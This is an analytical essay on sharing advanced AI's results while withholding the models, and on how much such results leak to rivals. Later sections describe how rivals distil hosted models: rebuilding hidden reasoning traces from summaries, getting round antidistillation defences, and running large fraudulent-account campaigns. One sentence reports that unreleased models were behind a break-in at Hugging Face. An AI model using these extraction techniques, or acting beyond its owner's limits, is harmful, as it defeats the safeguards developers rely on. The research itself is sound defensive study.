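# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI as finished outcomes rather than as knowledge

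## What it means to share results but not knowledge

The owner of a very capable AI system can let other people benefit from it without giving them the system or the knowledge behind it. For example, a hospital could receive a drug that works without learning how the AI found it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed this approach on 2 January 2016, less than a month after the company's launch. He wrote to his fellow founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" in agreement.

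OpenAI (2024) published the exchange on 5 March 2024, while Musk was suing the company, to show that he had never taken its mission as a promise to open-source AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). OpenAI chose the excerpt as a party to the lawsuit and left some things out. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, contains the fuller text. Sutskever was responding to a concern an unnamed correspondent had raised with Musk, that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too fast for anyone to react. If safe AI is also harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He added, in a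 parenthesis missing from the quotation in the main text of OpenAI's post, that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Brockman made a similar argument that March, in a draft reply to a magazine's fact checker. He wrote that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits of all of our research".

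Neither man explained how the benefits would reach people if the research did not. Most of the examples in OpenAI's 2024 post are of organisations using its models. Lifespan, the largest healthcare provider in Rhode Island, used GPT-4 to simplify its surgical consent forms from a college reading level to that of a twelve-year-old. Patients receive a finished result, a form they can read, and don't need to know anything about GPT-4. The hospital gets much more than that, because it can use GPT-4 itself.

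By late 2026 this had become a practical question. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate inside OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some of their staff doubt that anyone can release such models safely, and are discussing whether to keep the strongest ones for internal use only. Some would go further and stop training new ones. If the models stayed internal, outsiders would benefit through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

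Some results from unreleased AI models have already reached the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Unlike most results, a proof sets out its whole argument for anyone able to follow it, so mathematicians received the knowledge along with the result, and the companies withheld only the models.

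An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The recent break-in at Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models, supports this point because, according to Mills, unreleased models were behind it. Withholding a model limits what users and rivals can do with it, but doesn't restrict what the model may do on its owner's computers.

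The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), arguing that a developer that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its own successor. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen by default. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, which slows a company racing to build the next one. Patel proposes a rule that no developer could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. If he is right, then without such a rule the leading companies could drift into sharing only results, without ever adopting that as a policy.

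### The outcomes-only model

The *leading AI* is the most capable AI system at a given time, and the *leader* is the company or state that owns it. An *outcomes-only model* is a policy under which the leader shares the results of the leading AI's work but withholds the AI itself, its methods and its explanations. The leader shares only *finished outcomes*, which are benefits that recipients can enjoy without learning how they were produced.

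Sharing only outcomes is stricter than the arrangement in Mills's report. Customers can often question a product built on a strong model, and the answers may carry explanations out of the company. Under strict outcomes-only sharing, a customer would get a repaired network, for example, but no explanation of how it was repaired.

A leader's help can take four forms, and a town with polluted drinking water could receive any of them.

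- **Answers.** The town's engineer describes the problem to the AI, which identifies the pollutant and explains how to remove it. The town does the work itself.
- **Software.** The leader supplies a program that reads the sensors at the town's treatment plant and adjusts the chemicals hour by hour. The engineer need not understand the rules it follows.
- **Physical goods.** The leader sells the town a filter that the AI designed. The town fits it and replaces it when it wears out.
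- **Services.** The leader sends its own people and machines to clean up the source and run the plant. The residents turn on the tap.

In all four cases the town may end up with equally clean water, but the cases differ in what else they leave it with. The engineer who got an explanation can treat the next well without help and teach the neighbouring town to do the same. If the town got a program or a filter, it keeps it, and a curious person can take it apart. After a service, the town may have only the water and the knowledge that someone was able to clean it. These differences matter to a leader with rivals because each form causes a different amount of *capability leakage*, the time or money that an output saves someone trying to reproduce what the leader can do.

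In practice, one offer can combine different forms of sharing. A filter comes with instructions, and a repair crew may leave a new control program running at the plant. Classifying an offer therefore means looking at everything the recipient gets, regardless of what the contract calls it.

Governments already share some results while keeping the means of producing them. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data from tracking objects in orbit to help prevent satellite collisions. A satellite operator can use the data to avoid an object without owning the equipment that tracked it. The arrangement has worked between states that have little trust in each other, though it helps that a collision in orbit threatens everyone's satellites, including American ones.

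### Leads, and how rivals close them

A *lead* is the time, say nine months, that the nearest rival would need to build an AI as capable as the leading one. That single figure leaves out a lot. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities people mean when they speak of leading in AI, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in one model would turn into military domination. A rival might catch up in mathematics well before drug design, or trail in both but have better factories.

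There are obvious commercial reasons for keeping a lead. There is also a safety argument, because a leader that is a year ahead can spend some of that year testing and correcting its systems and still be in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend). He would gain the time through coordination between companies and governments, and he wants the United States to keep its lead while it slows down.

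A third argument is geopolitical. In a paper on the United States and China, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for everyone, and that the main task now is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic profits from its own lead, which is a reason to read both arguments with some care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that although a company that is ahead can push others harder towards good safety practices, being ahead also accelerates the field.

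How fast a rival catches up depends partly on how the leader lets people use its AI. With *hosted access*, the model runs on its owner's computers and users receive only its output. The owner can keep records, refuse a request or close an account. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Users can then study, modify and run the model with nobody watching, and its developer cannot take it back.

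One company may share only the results of one model but publish the weights of another. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026), the open model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Someone who runs it on their own machines can keep using it whatever Meta decides later.

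Hosted access keeps a model's parameters private, but a rival can learn from the model's outputs without them. In *distillation*, a developer trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many requests, saves the replies, and trains the student to produce similar replies to similar requests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach. Anthropic believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it restricted distillation and also closed the gaps in its controls on chips and cloud computing. This estimate does not separate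 the effect of restricting distillation from that of the other measures.

An outcomes-only approach would restrict access more than hosting does, because nobody outside the company could query the AI. A rival could not collect millions of its replies, although it might still learn something from the goods and programs the company distributes.

### How this differs from sharing money, access or resources

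People who write about spreading the gains from AI usually have other arrangements in mind. The fullest catalogue comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide what a country or company could share into three categories:

1. *Development resources*: computing power, data, technical talent, and information about how developers train their models.
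2. *Access to advanced AI systems*: through finished applications, through programming interfaces (which let other software send requests to a hosted model), or through open models.
3. *Financial proceeds*: part of the profits of AI companies, or of the taxes on them.

A leader that shares only outcomes would most want to keep development resources, since they are the means of building a competing AI. Giving money is harmless with most recipients, but money is also the most flexible thing to receive, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a recipient can spend it on AI resources. A rival state could use a cash transfer to buy chips, which it could not do with clean water. But because finished outcomes can't be spent, they are less attractive to a recipient that would rather choose for itself what to buy.

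The access category overlaps most with the four forms, covering several of them. The town's engineer can get answers through a chat application. A local firm can use a programming interface to build software for the treatment plant, and an open model is itself software that the town can keep. If the hosted system can carry out tasks on the town's computers, access begins to look like a service. None of the categories covers physical goods. A filter designed by an AI, for example, is not an AI system, an input to one, or money. The grouping suits the question Dennis and colleagues ask, which is how the gains from AI could reach more countries. It is too coarse for a leader worried about its lead, because it puts a single reply in a chat window in the same category as a full set of downloadable parameters.

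Finished outcomes can also reach people whom access to AI cannot. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 20 per cent or more of average annual income in low-income countries. A villager who drinks from a cleaned well needs neither the connection nor the subscription. But Dennis and colleagues find that one of the main motives behind calls for benefit sharing is technological self-determination, the wish of poorer countries to take part in developing AI. Sharing only outcomes does nothing to meet that wish, because it withholds the knowledge those countries would need.

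It is still unclear whether the outcomes-only model is feasible and whether it would be legitimate. It may not be feasible because rivals can take goods apart and study programs, and even a perfectly guarded success shows them that the thing is possible. A leader may therefore be unable to share much of value without giving away part of its lead. The question of legitimacy arises because benefit sharing can create dependencies that the leading AI states then use to influence the countries they supply, as Clare, Manning and Dennis warn in a summary of the same study. Recipients would be more dependent than usual under an outcomes-only model, because they could not see how their supplier achieves its results and could not easily learn to achieve them themselves.

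## What can leak, and how to measure it

A leader that wants to share results and keep its lead needs to know what each result would give away. Four different things can leak from an output:

- *The content of the result*: what it consists of, such as the structure of a molecule.
- *The method*: the steps that produced this particular result.
- *The general ability*: what it takes to produce more results of the same kind.
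- *The proof of possibility*: the bare fact that somebody has done it.

An output can reveal one of these completely and almost nothing about another. Suppose the leader's AI discovers a drug and the leader sells it as a pill. A chemist who buys the pill can usually work out the molecule's structure with standard laboratory equipment, and the leader has probably published it in a patent. Finding a cheap way to manufacture the molecule takes more effort, because the pill contains only the end product and perhaps a few impurities that hint at how it was made. The pill contains almost no clue to how the AI picked this molecule out of millions.

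In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A computer can verify every step of such a proof. The conjecture implies that no fast method exists for calculating a certain number, the permanent, from a large table of numbers. Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper. As with the Riemann hypothesis, readers get the whole argument but not the means to build an AI that finds such arguments. Mathematicians did gain some general ability, though. Tom Gur of Cambridge considers the work far beyond earlier techniques and a source of tools for studying how hard other problems are.

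Suppose the leader treats a patient in its own clinic and sends her home cured. Her doctors can confirm that she is well, but they cannot tell what cured her unless the treatment left a trace, such as a scar or residue in her blood.

| Output | Content | Method | General ability | Proof of possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sold as a pill | Fully | Partly | Hardly at all | Fully |
| Published machine-checked proof | Fully | Hardly at all | Partly, through new techniques | Fully |
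| Patient cured in the leader's clinic | Fully, but it is only her health | Not at all, if no trace remains | Not at all | Fully |

In all three cases, outsiders learn that the result is possible. A leader could prevent this only by hiding the result, and then few people could benefit from it.

### Leakage as time saved

To compare leaks, it helps to ask how much sooner a particular rival could reach a particular target. Let *T*₀ be the time the rival would need without the output, and *T*₁ the time it needs with it. The leakage is then

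*L* = 1 − *T*₁/*T*₀

*L* is 0 if the output doesn't help the rival and 1 if it lets the rival reproduce the target at once. A misleading output, such as a product with decoy parts, could make *L* negative. The same formula works with cost in place of time, though the two results may differ. A company that copies a drug's molecule saves the whole cost of discovering it, but may still have to wait years for clinical trials.

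In a hypothetical case, a leader sells a water filter that its AI designed, and a rival company buys one and takes it apart.

| What the rival wants to reproduce | *T*₀ (months) | *T*₁ (months) | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| This filter | 40 | 4 | 0.90 |
| An equally good filter for another pollutant | 30 | 24 | 0.20 |
| The leading AI | 24 | 23.8 | 0.008 |

Having the filter saves nine tenths of the work of copying the filter, but less than a hundredth of the work of copying the AI. A measure of how much an output leaks must therefore name the target being copied. The first row matters to a leader that depends on income from selling filters, but not to one that cares only about staying ahead in AI.

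When the target is the leading AI and the rival is the nearest one, *T*₀ is the lead, and *L* is the fraction of the lead that the output destroys. In the example, the leader loses about six days out of two years. It would lose more if it sold many different products that each contained a hint, although the losses would not simply add up. Two products may give the same hint, or their hints may be useless until a rival combines them.

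*T*₀ is hard to know in practice because, once an output is public, nobody can observe how long the same rival would have taken without it. Any value of *L* therefore rests on a comparison or a guess. Surveys of industrial imitation provide some evidence for goods, and distillation experiments provide some for answers.

### Leakage in bits

Computer scientists have a more exact measure in the theory of quantitative information flow, which measures how much an observer learns from a program's outputs. They developed it for a narrower problem, which is that programs that handle secrets often give away a little about them. When a login page rejects a wrong password, for example, the person typing learns that the correct password is something else.

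Researchers in the field had mostly relied on Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a secret. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) argued that this measure gives poor guarantees against an observer who gets one try at guessing. For instance, a rival might think there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader used a well-known method, and otherwise consider about a million obscure ones equally likely. A rival that guesses the well-known method will be right half the time, even though the Shannon entropy is 11 bits, the same as for a secret with 2,048 equally likely values.

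Smith's alternative starts from the observer's chance of guessing correctly in one try, which he calls the secret's vulnerability, *V*. *Min-entropy leakage* compares this chance before and after the observer sees the output:

leakage in bits = log₂(*V* after / *V* before)

Suppose a rival knows of 1,000 candidate methods for making the filter, all equally likely. Its chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 1,000. Taking the filter apart rules out all but 10, which raises the chance to 1 in 10. This 100-fold increase is a leak of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Each bit doubles the rival's chance.

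Bits don't measure how much those guesses are worth to the rival. If it tests the methods one at a time and each test takes a day, it will need about 500 days on average to find the right one among 1,000, and five or six days to find it among 10. If the rival has nothing else to do, *L* is about 0.99. But if it must then spend four years building a factory, the total falls only from about 1,960 days to 1,466, and *L* is about 0.25. If each test takes a minute instead of a day, the same 6.6 bits save about eight hours in four years. Later versions of the theory deal with part of this problem by adding a gain function, which scores each guess by its value to the observer. They still assume that the observer can list the possible secrets and attach probabilities to them, which a rival can't do if it has never thought of the right method.

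The idea of narrowing a list is useful even without numbers. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. But they said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, that they do not affect the newest American standards (which are meant to withstand quantum computers), and that they are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. A hostile reader can use each of these statements to shorten the list of possible weaknesses. Defenders need some of the same information to know which systems are safe to move to. The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, without explaining why. A rival that knew how long the search had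 taken could better judge whether to begin its own.

### Proof of possibility

Even if the two companies had published only the first sentence of their statement, other laboratories would have learned that there was something to find. Knowing that can be enough to make them start looking, as a short calculation shows, again with invented figures.

A research programme would cost a rival $400 million, and success would be worth $2 billion. The rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the goal is possible at all, and a 50 per cent chance that it would succeed if so. Its overall chance of success is therefore 10 per cent, and its expected gain is $200 million. That is half the cost, so the rival doesn't start. Then the leader announces that it has reached the goal, without revealing anything about its method. The rival now knows that the goal is possible, so its chance of success rises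 to 50 per cent and its expected gain rises to $1 billion, which is $600 million more than the programme costs.

The leader can discourage the rival by making the product available to everyone at a low price. Being second may then be worth only $700 million, which makes the expected gain $350 million, and the rival stays out. This helps only against rivals that want the money. A state that does not want to depend on the leader may pay for the search anyway.

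The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known historical case. By the summer of 1945 the Soviet Union had a small bomb project, and spies including the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given it detailed information about the American design. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, and the project became a national priority. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet leadership had not grasped the bomb's importance before then. Much of the method had reached Moscow months earlier, but it had not led to a commitment on that scale. Hiroshima showed both that a bomb would work and what it could do to a city and to the balance of power, so it made a bomb seem more valuable as well as more feasible. The war was also ending, which freed people and money.

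A case from 2026 comes closer to an experiment, because the discoverers set out to reveal that their discovery existed and almost nothing else. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things. How large it must be depends mainly on the computing resources needed for one operation, point addition. Researchers at Google found a circuit (a sequence of elementary operations) that performs it with far fewer resources. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company wanted to let others verify the danger without showing attackers how to exploit it.

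Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing people that a statement is true without showing them why. The researchers wrote a program that checks whether the secret circuit adds points correctly on nine thousand random inputs, and the proof shows that some circuit of the stated size passes this check. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement still leaked that the point addition uses a classical reversible circuit (ordinary logic that can also run backwards) and windowed arithmetic (which handles numbers in chunks with the help of a table).

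The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, matched the result in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) and published everything, including his code. His circuits need about 1.5 per cent more qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) than Google's, but between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations. The demanding step in point addition is a multiplication that relies on Euclid's algorithm, a procedure for finding common divisors. His main idea, taken from an earlier paper, is to record only which steps the algorithm took, rather than all the intermediate numbers, and to replay that record later to rebuild what the circuit needs.

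Craig Gidney, who had found Google's circuit, recognised the idea. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he writes that four months before the zero-knowledge proof, his group had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that explained a way to multiply using less space. Anyone who read the old papers could make the connection. He had expected this, and gives three reasons why such secrets don't last. First, announcing a solution while withholding it attracts attention, which in such a small field could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Second, a solution is easier to find when people know it exists, as when the student George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, violent people learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now thinks Google should have published the circuit,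 as he had originally intended to do.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the proof of possibility. The multiplication technique had been public for about four months before the announcement, and nobody had published a matching circuit. One appeared within two months of the announcement, which suggests that the announcement mattered. But Schrottenloher might have needed much longer without the earlier paper, and someone might have made the connection even if Google had not announced its result. Progress continued, and by October, according to *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026), there was a circuit that used 893 qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's smallest, and stayed within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates.

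### Know-how

Schrottenloher could test his circuits by simulating them on an ordinary computer. Most technologies are harder to reproduce because making a working copy also takes practical skill, or *know-how*. The classic study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. People pass on tacit knowledge largely by working together.

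MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and on the recollections of weapons designers. In an article for The Independent, they described how the physicists of the Manhattan Project badly misjudged the work, expecting the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

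Later programmes fit this account. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design, but it was not tested until August 1949, four years after Stalin decided to build one. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, yet it still needed more than five years after deciding in 1947 to build its own bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the skills, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. Blueprints would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

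This evidence may overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Designers have an interest in stressing skills that only they possess, particularly in 1995, when their laboratories faced a permanent end to nuclear testing. Other shortages could also explain the long programmes. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, and institutions able to run a huge construction project. A shortage of any of these could cause several years' delay. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions. Every state in these examples eventually got its bomb, so the record supports the view that missing know-how delays a capable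 rival, perhaps by years, but not that it stops one.

Finished outcomes carry very little know-how, which helps a leader that shares them. The skill stays with the people and systems that did the work, unless the people change jobs. It is uncertain how long this will protect a lead in AI, because a rival with capable AI models of its own may be able to rebuild missing skills much faster than the engineers of the 1940s could.

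### What the recipient already knows

The same output can be useless to one recipient and decisive for another. *Absorptive Capacity*, by the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990), gives the standard explanation. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A company's own research therefore leads to new products and also helps the company understand what its competitors are doing. Cohen and Levinthal found support for this in a survey of research managers in American manufacturing, combined with data on companies' research spending. The test was indirect because it measured how much companies spent, not how much they learned from others.

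Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days turning the proof of the theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic published all 13 million lines of the resulting code in September 2026. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it, and would understand it only after years of training in mathematics. A rival with software that can search and reuse its 29,500 intermediate theorems could benefit much sooner.

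Leakage is highest for recipients that know enough to understand the output but are still far from producing it themselves, so more skill does not always mean more leakage. In the invented filter example, a workshop without a chemist might need 100 months to develop a filter alone and 95 with a sample to study, so *L* is 0.05. For the rival company in the table, *L* was 0.9. A third company, one month away from finishing its own equally good filter, might save three days, so *L* is about 0.1. When Anthropic published its proof of VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI followed within hours with a proof that differed in some key steps. OpenAI presumably already had its own proof and gained almost nothing from Anthropic's, while other mathematicians got the answer to a question that had been open for 47 years.

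How much an output leaks therefore depends on who receives it. Supplying only customers that can't copy a product may not prevent leakage, because they can resell it. A town that could never reproduce a filter, for example, can still sell a used one to a company that could. For anything that can change hands, the leader has to estimate *L* for the most capable rival likely to obtain it, rather than for the first customer.

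## Answers and explanations

An AI's reply can leak knowledge in two ways. A developer can collect millions of replies and train another model on them, or a person can read a single reply and learn something. The effect on models is easier to measure, because researchers can train the same model several times, changing only the replies.

### How a student learns from a teacher's replies

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and many developers use it with permission. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for training custom versions of its models. The procedure is the same with or without permission:

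1. The developer saves the teacher's replies to a set of questions, for example 10,000 mathematics problems.
2. It shows the student a question and the start of the saved reply. The student gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.
3. It adjusts the student's parameters slightly, so that the token the teacher really wrote becomes more probable, and moves on to the next token.
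4. It goes through the whole collection in this way, usually several times.

The aim of all these adjustments is to make one number as small as possible:

loss = average over all examples of −log *p*(reply | question)

Here *p*(reply | question) is the probability that the student, given the question, would write exactly the teacher's reply. The loss is zero if the student is certain to write that reply, and grows as the reply becomes less likely. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns it into a sum with one term per token. The reply can be an answer alone, or a *reasoning trace* (the step-by-step text a model writes while working towards an answer) followed by the answer.

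Suppose the question is how long it takes to fill a 12,000-litre tank if a pump adds 50 litres a minute and a leak loses 10. The answer is 300 minutes. A student trained on "300" can reduce its loss by memorising that 300 follows this question, which won't help it with a tank of another size. The trace would subtract the leak from the inflow to get 40 litres a minute, and divide 12,000 by 40. A student trained on the trace practises both steps, which recur in thousands of other problems. It also learns to write down intermediate results, each of which makes the next one easier to predict.

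Traces also contain much more text to learn from. On one set of questions, traces from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, and each token is a small training example for the student model. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, calls traces a prime target because they reflect how a model reasons toward its output. Commercial services therefore usually hide them and show customers the final answer with at most a short summary of the reasoning.

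### Rebuilding hidden reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace protects the teacher model only if nobody can write a useful substitute from what remains visible. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tests whether someone can write such a substitute.

The researchers began with a stand-in for the teacher, a model whose reasoning anyone can read, and collected its traces on 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic. Another model condensed each trace into a summary like those that commercial services display. The researchers then trained a rebuilding model to produce a full trace from a question, a summary and an answer. They asked the teacher 10,000 different questions, had the rebuilding model write a plausible trace for each reply, and trained students on the result. A rebuilt trace need not match the teacher's own reasoning,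 as long as it is good training material.

There were two teachers. DeepSeek-R1 (R1 for short) is an open-weight model that shows its reasoning, so the researchers could compare rebuilt traces with real ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini hides its reasoning. The stand-in was either R1 or a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The students were versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open. Each student trained on one of five kinds of material:

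- the teacher's answers
- the teacher's summaries and answers
- the stand-in's own traces and answers
- rebuilt traces and the teacher's answers
- the teacher's real traces and answers, which were available only for R1

The table shows the percentage of problems that the students then solved on MATH500, a test of competition-level mathematics.

| Training material | Qwen, taught by R1 | Llama, taught by R1 | Qwen, taught by GPT-5.4 mini | Llama, taught by GPT-5.4 mini |
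|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 71.2 | 42.1 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 13.0 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Weak stand-in's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 63.2 | 48.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, weak stand-in | 71.8 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 48.3 |
| Rebuilt traces, R1 as stand-in | 74.4 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 52.4 |
| Teacher's real traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | hidden | hidden |

Training Qwen on R1's answers alone lowered its score from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's makers had already tuned it for this test, so further training could easily harm it. A rival that trains on whatever it can see may therefore damage its own model.

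Llama scored 52.4 per cent after training on reasoning rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's replies, against 16.4 per cent after training on the same model's summaries and answers. This is the most striking comparison, but it exaggerates the benefit of rebuilding, because Llama scored 42.1 per cent before any training. Rebuilding therefore added about 10 points, roughly a fifth of the distance to the teacher's 91.4 per cent.

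The choice of stand-in matters too. R1 scores 91.6 per cent on this test, so it was already as good as the teacher whose reasoning it helped to rebuild. Anyone with R1 could have trained Llama on R1's own traces and reached 59.6 per cent without using GPT-5.4 mini. A rival of the leading AI by definition has no stand-in as good as the leader, so the rows for the weak stand-in are closer to the rival's position. In those rows, with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Llama scored about 6 points higher than it did without training, and Qwen about 2 points higher. The rebuilt traces still helped Qwen far more than the weak stand-in's own traces, which lowered its score.

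More questions helped, but by less each time. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and R1 as the stand-in, going from 5,000 to 10,000 questions raised Qwen's score by about 11 points, and another 5,000 added only about 3. But Llama got worse on a programming test with either rebuilt traces or R1's real ones.

So the visible text can still be useful for training when the trace is hidden, but this doesn't show that a rival could copy a leading model by training on that text. Small student models can learn a lot from almost any competent teacher model. A large model that already reasons well might gain less from the same replies, or it might be able to make more use of them. Test scores also don't measure how many months a rival would save, which is what a leading developer wants to know.

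A rival would also probably keep training its model after distillation. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues added this stage in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Immediately after distillation, a student trained on rebuilt traces did worse than one trained on full traces, but after reinforcement learning the gap almost disappeared on the harder tests. Their explanation is that a student only has to solve a hard problem occasionally for reinforcement learning to make it do so reliably. They found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers, although their students had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics.

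### Defences against a student that adapts

Another way to protect a model is to leave its reasoning visible but make it poor training material. *Antidistillation sampling* does this by steering the model's word choices away from text that would most help a student model trained on it. The protected model still usually reaches the right answer.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on school-level word problems. The defence lowered the teacher's own accuracy from 87 to 82 per cent, and that of a student that trained on every trace equally from 57 to 34 per cent. But a student that gave more weight to the most useful traces reached 52 per cent, so it lost only about 5 points, as much as the teacher did. On a harder set of problems, the same reweighting raised the student's accuracy from 9 to 13 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a student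 of an undefended teacher. The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound on the leakage, because their student only reweighted the traces it already had.

Javaheri and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, the weakest of which reduced the teacher's performance by a tenth. After reinforcement learning, students of the weakly and moderately defended teachers did almost as well as students of an undefended one. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it reduced the teacher's performance by 86 per cent.

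Both experiments used small models and mathematics, so they can't establish how well such defences would work at the scale of a leading AI. But they show that a developer shouldn't trust a test in which the attacker doesn't try to get round the defence.

### Campaigns and defences in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks down the 16 million exchanges that the three Chinese companies allegedly had with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill in coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks, which a student model can also learn from a record of an agent's actions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic there within 24 hours.

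Collecting replies on this scale is cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid $173 for 10,000 replies from GPT-5.4 mini. At that price, 16 million would cost about $280,000. Claude's replies were probably longer and more expensive, but even at ten times the price the total would be under $3 million.

Nobody outside the three companies knows how much their models gained from distillation. Anthropic writes that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that much of what people call distillation is one stage in a long process. A developer might use a strong model to create examples for a small specialised model, which then prepares the data for a third. It is then hard to say how much of the third model's ability came from the first. Sokhansanj (2026), in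 *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions.

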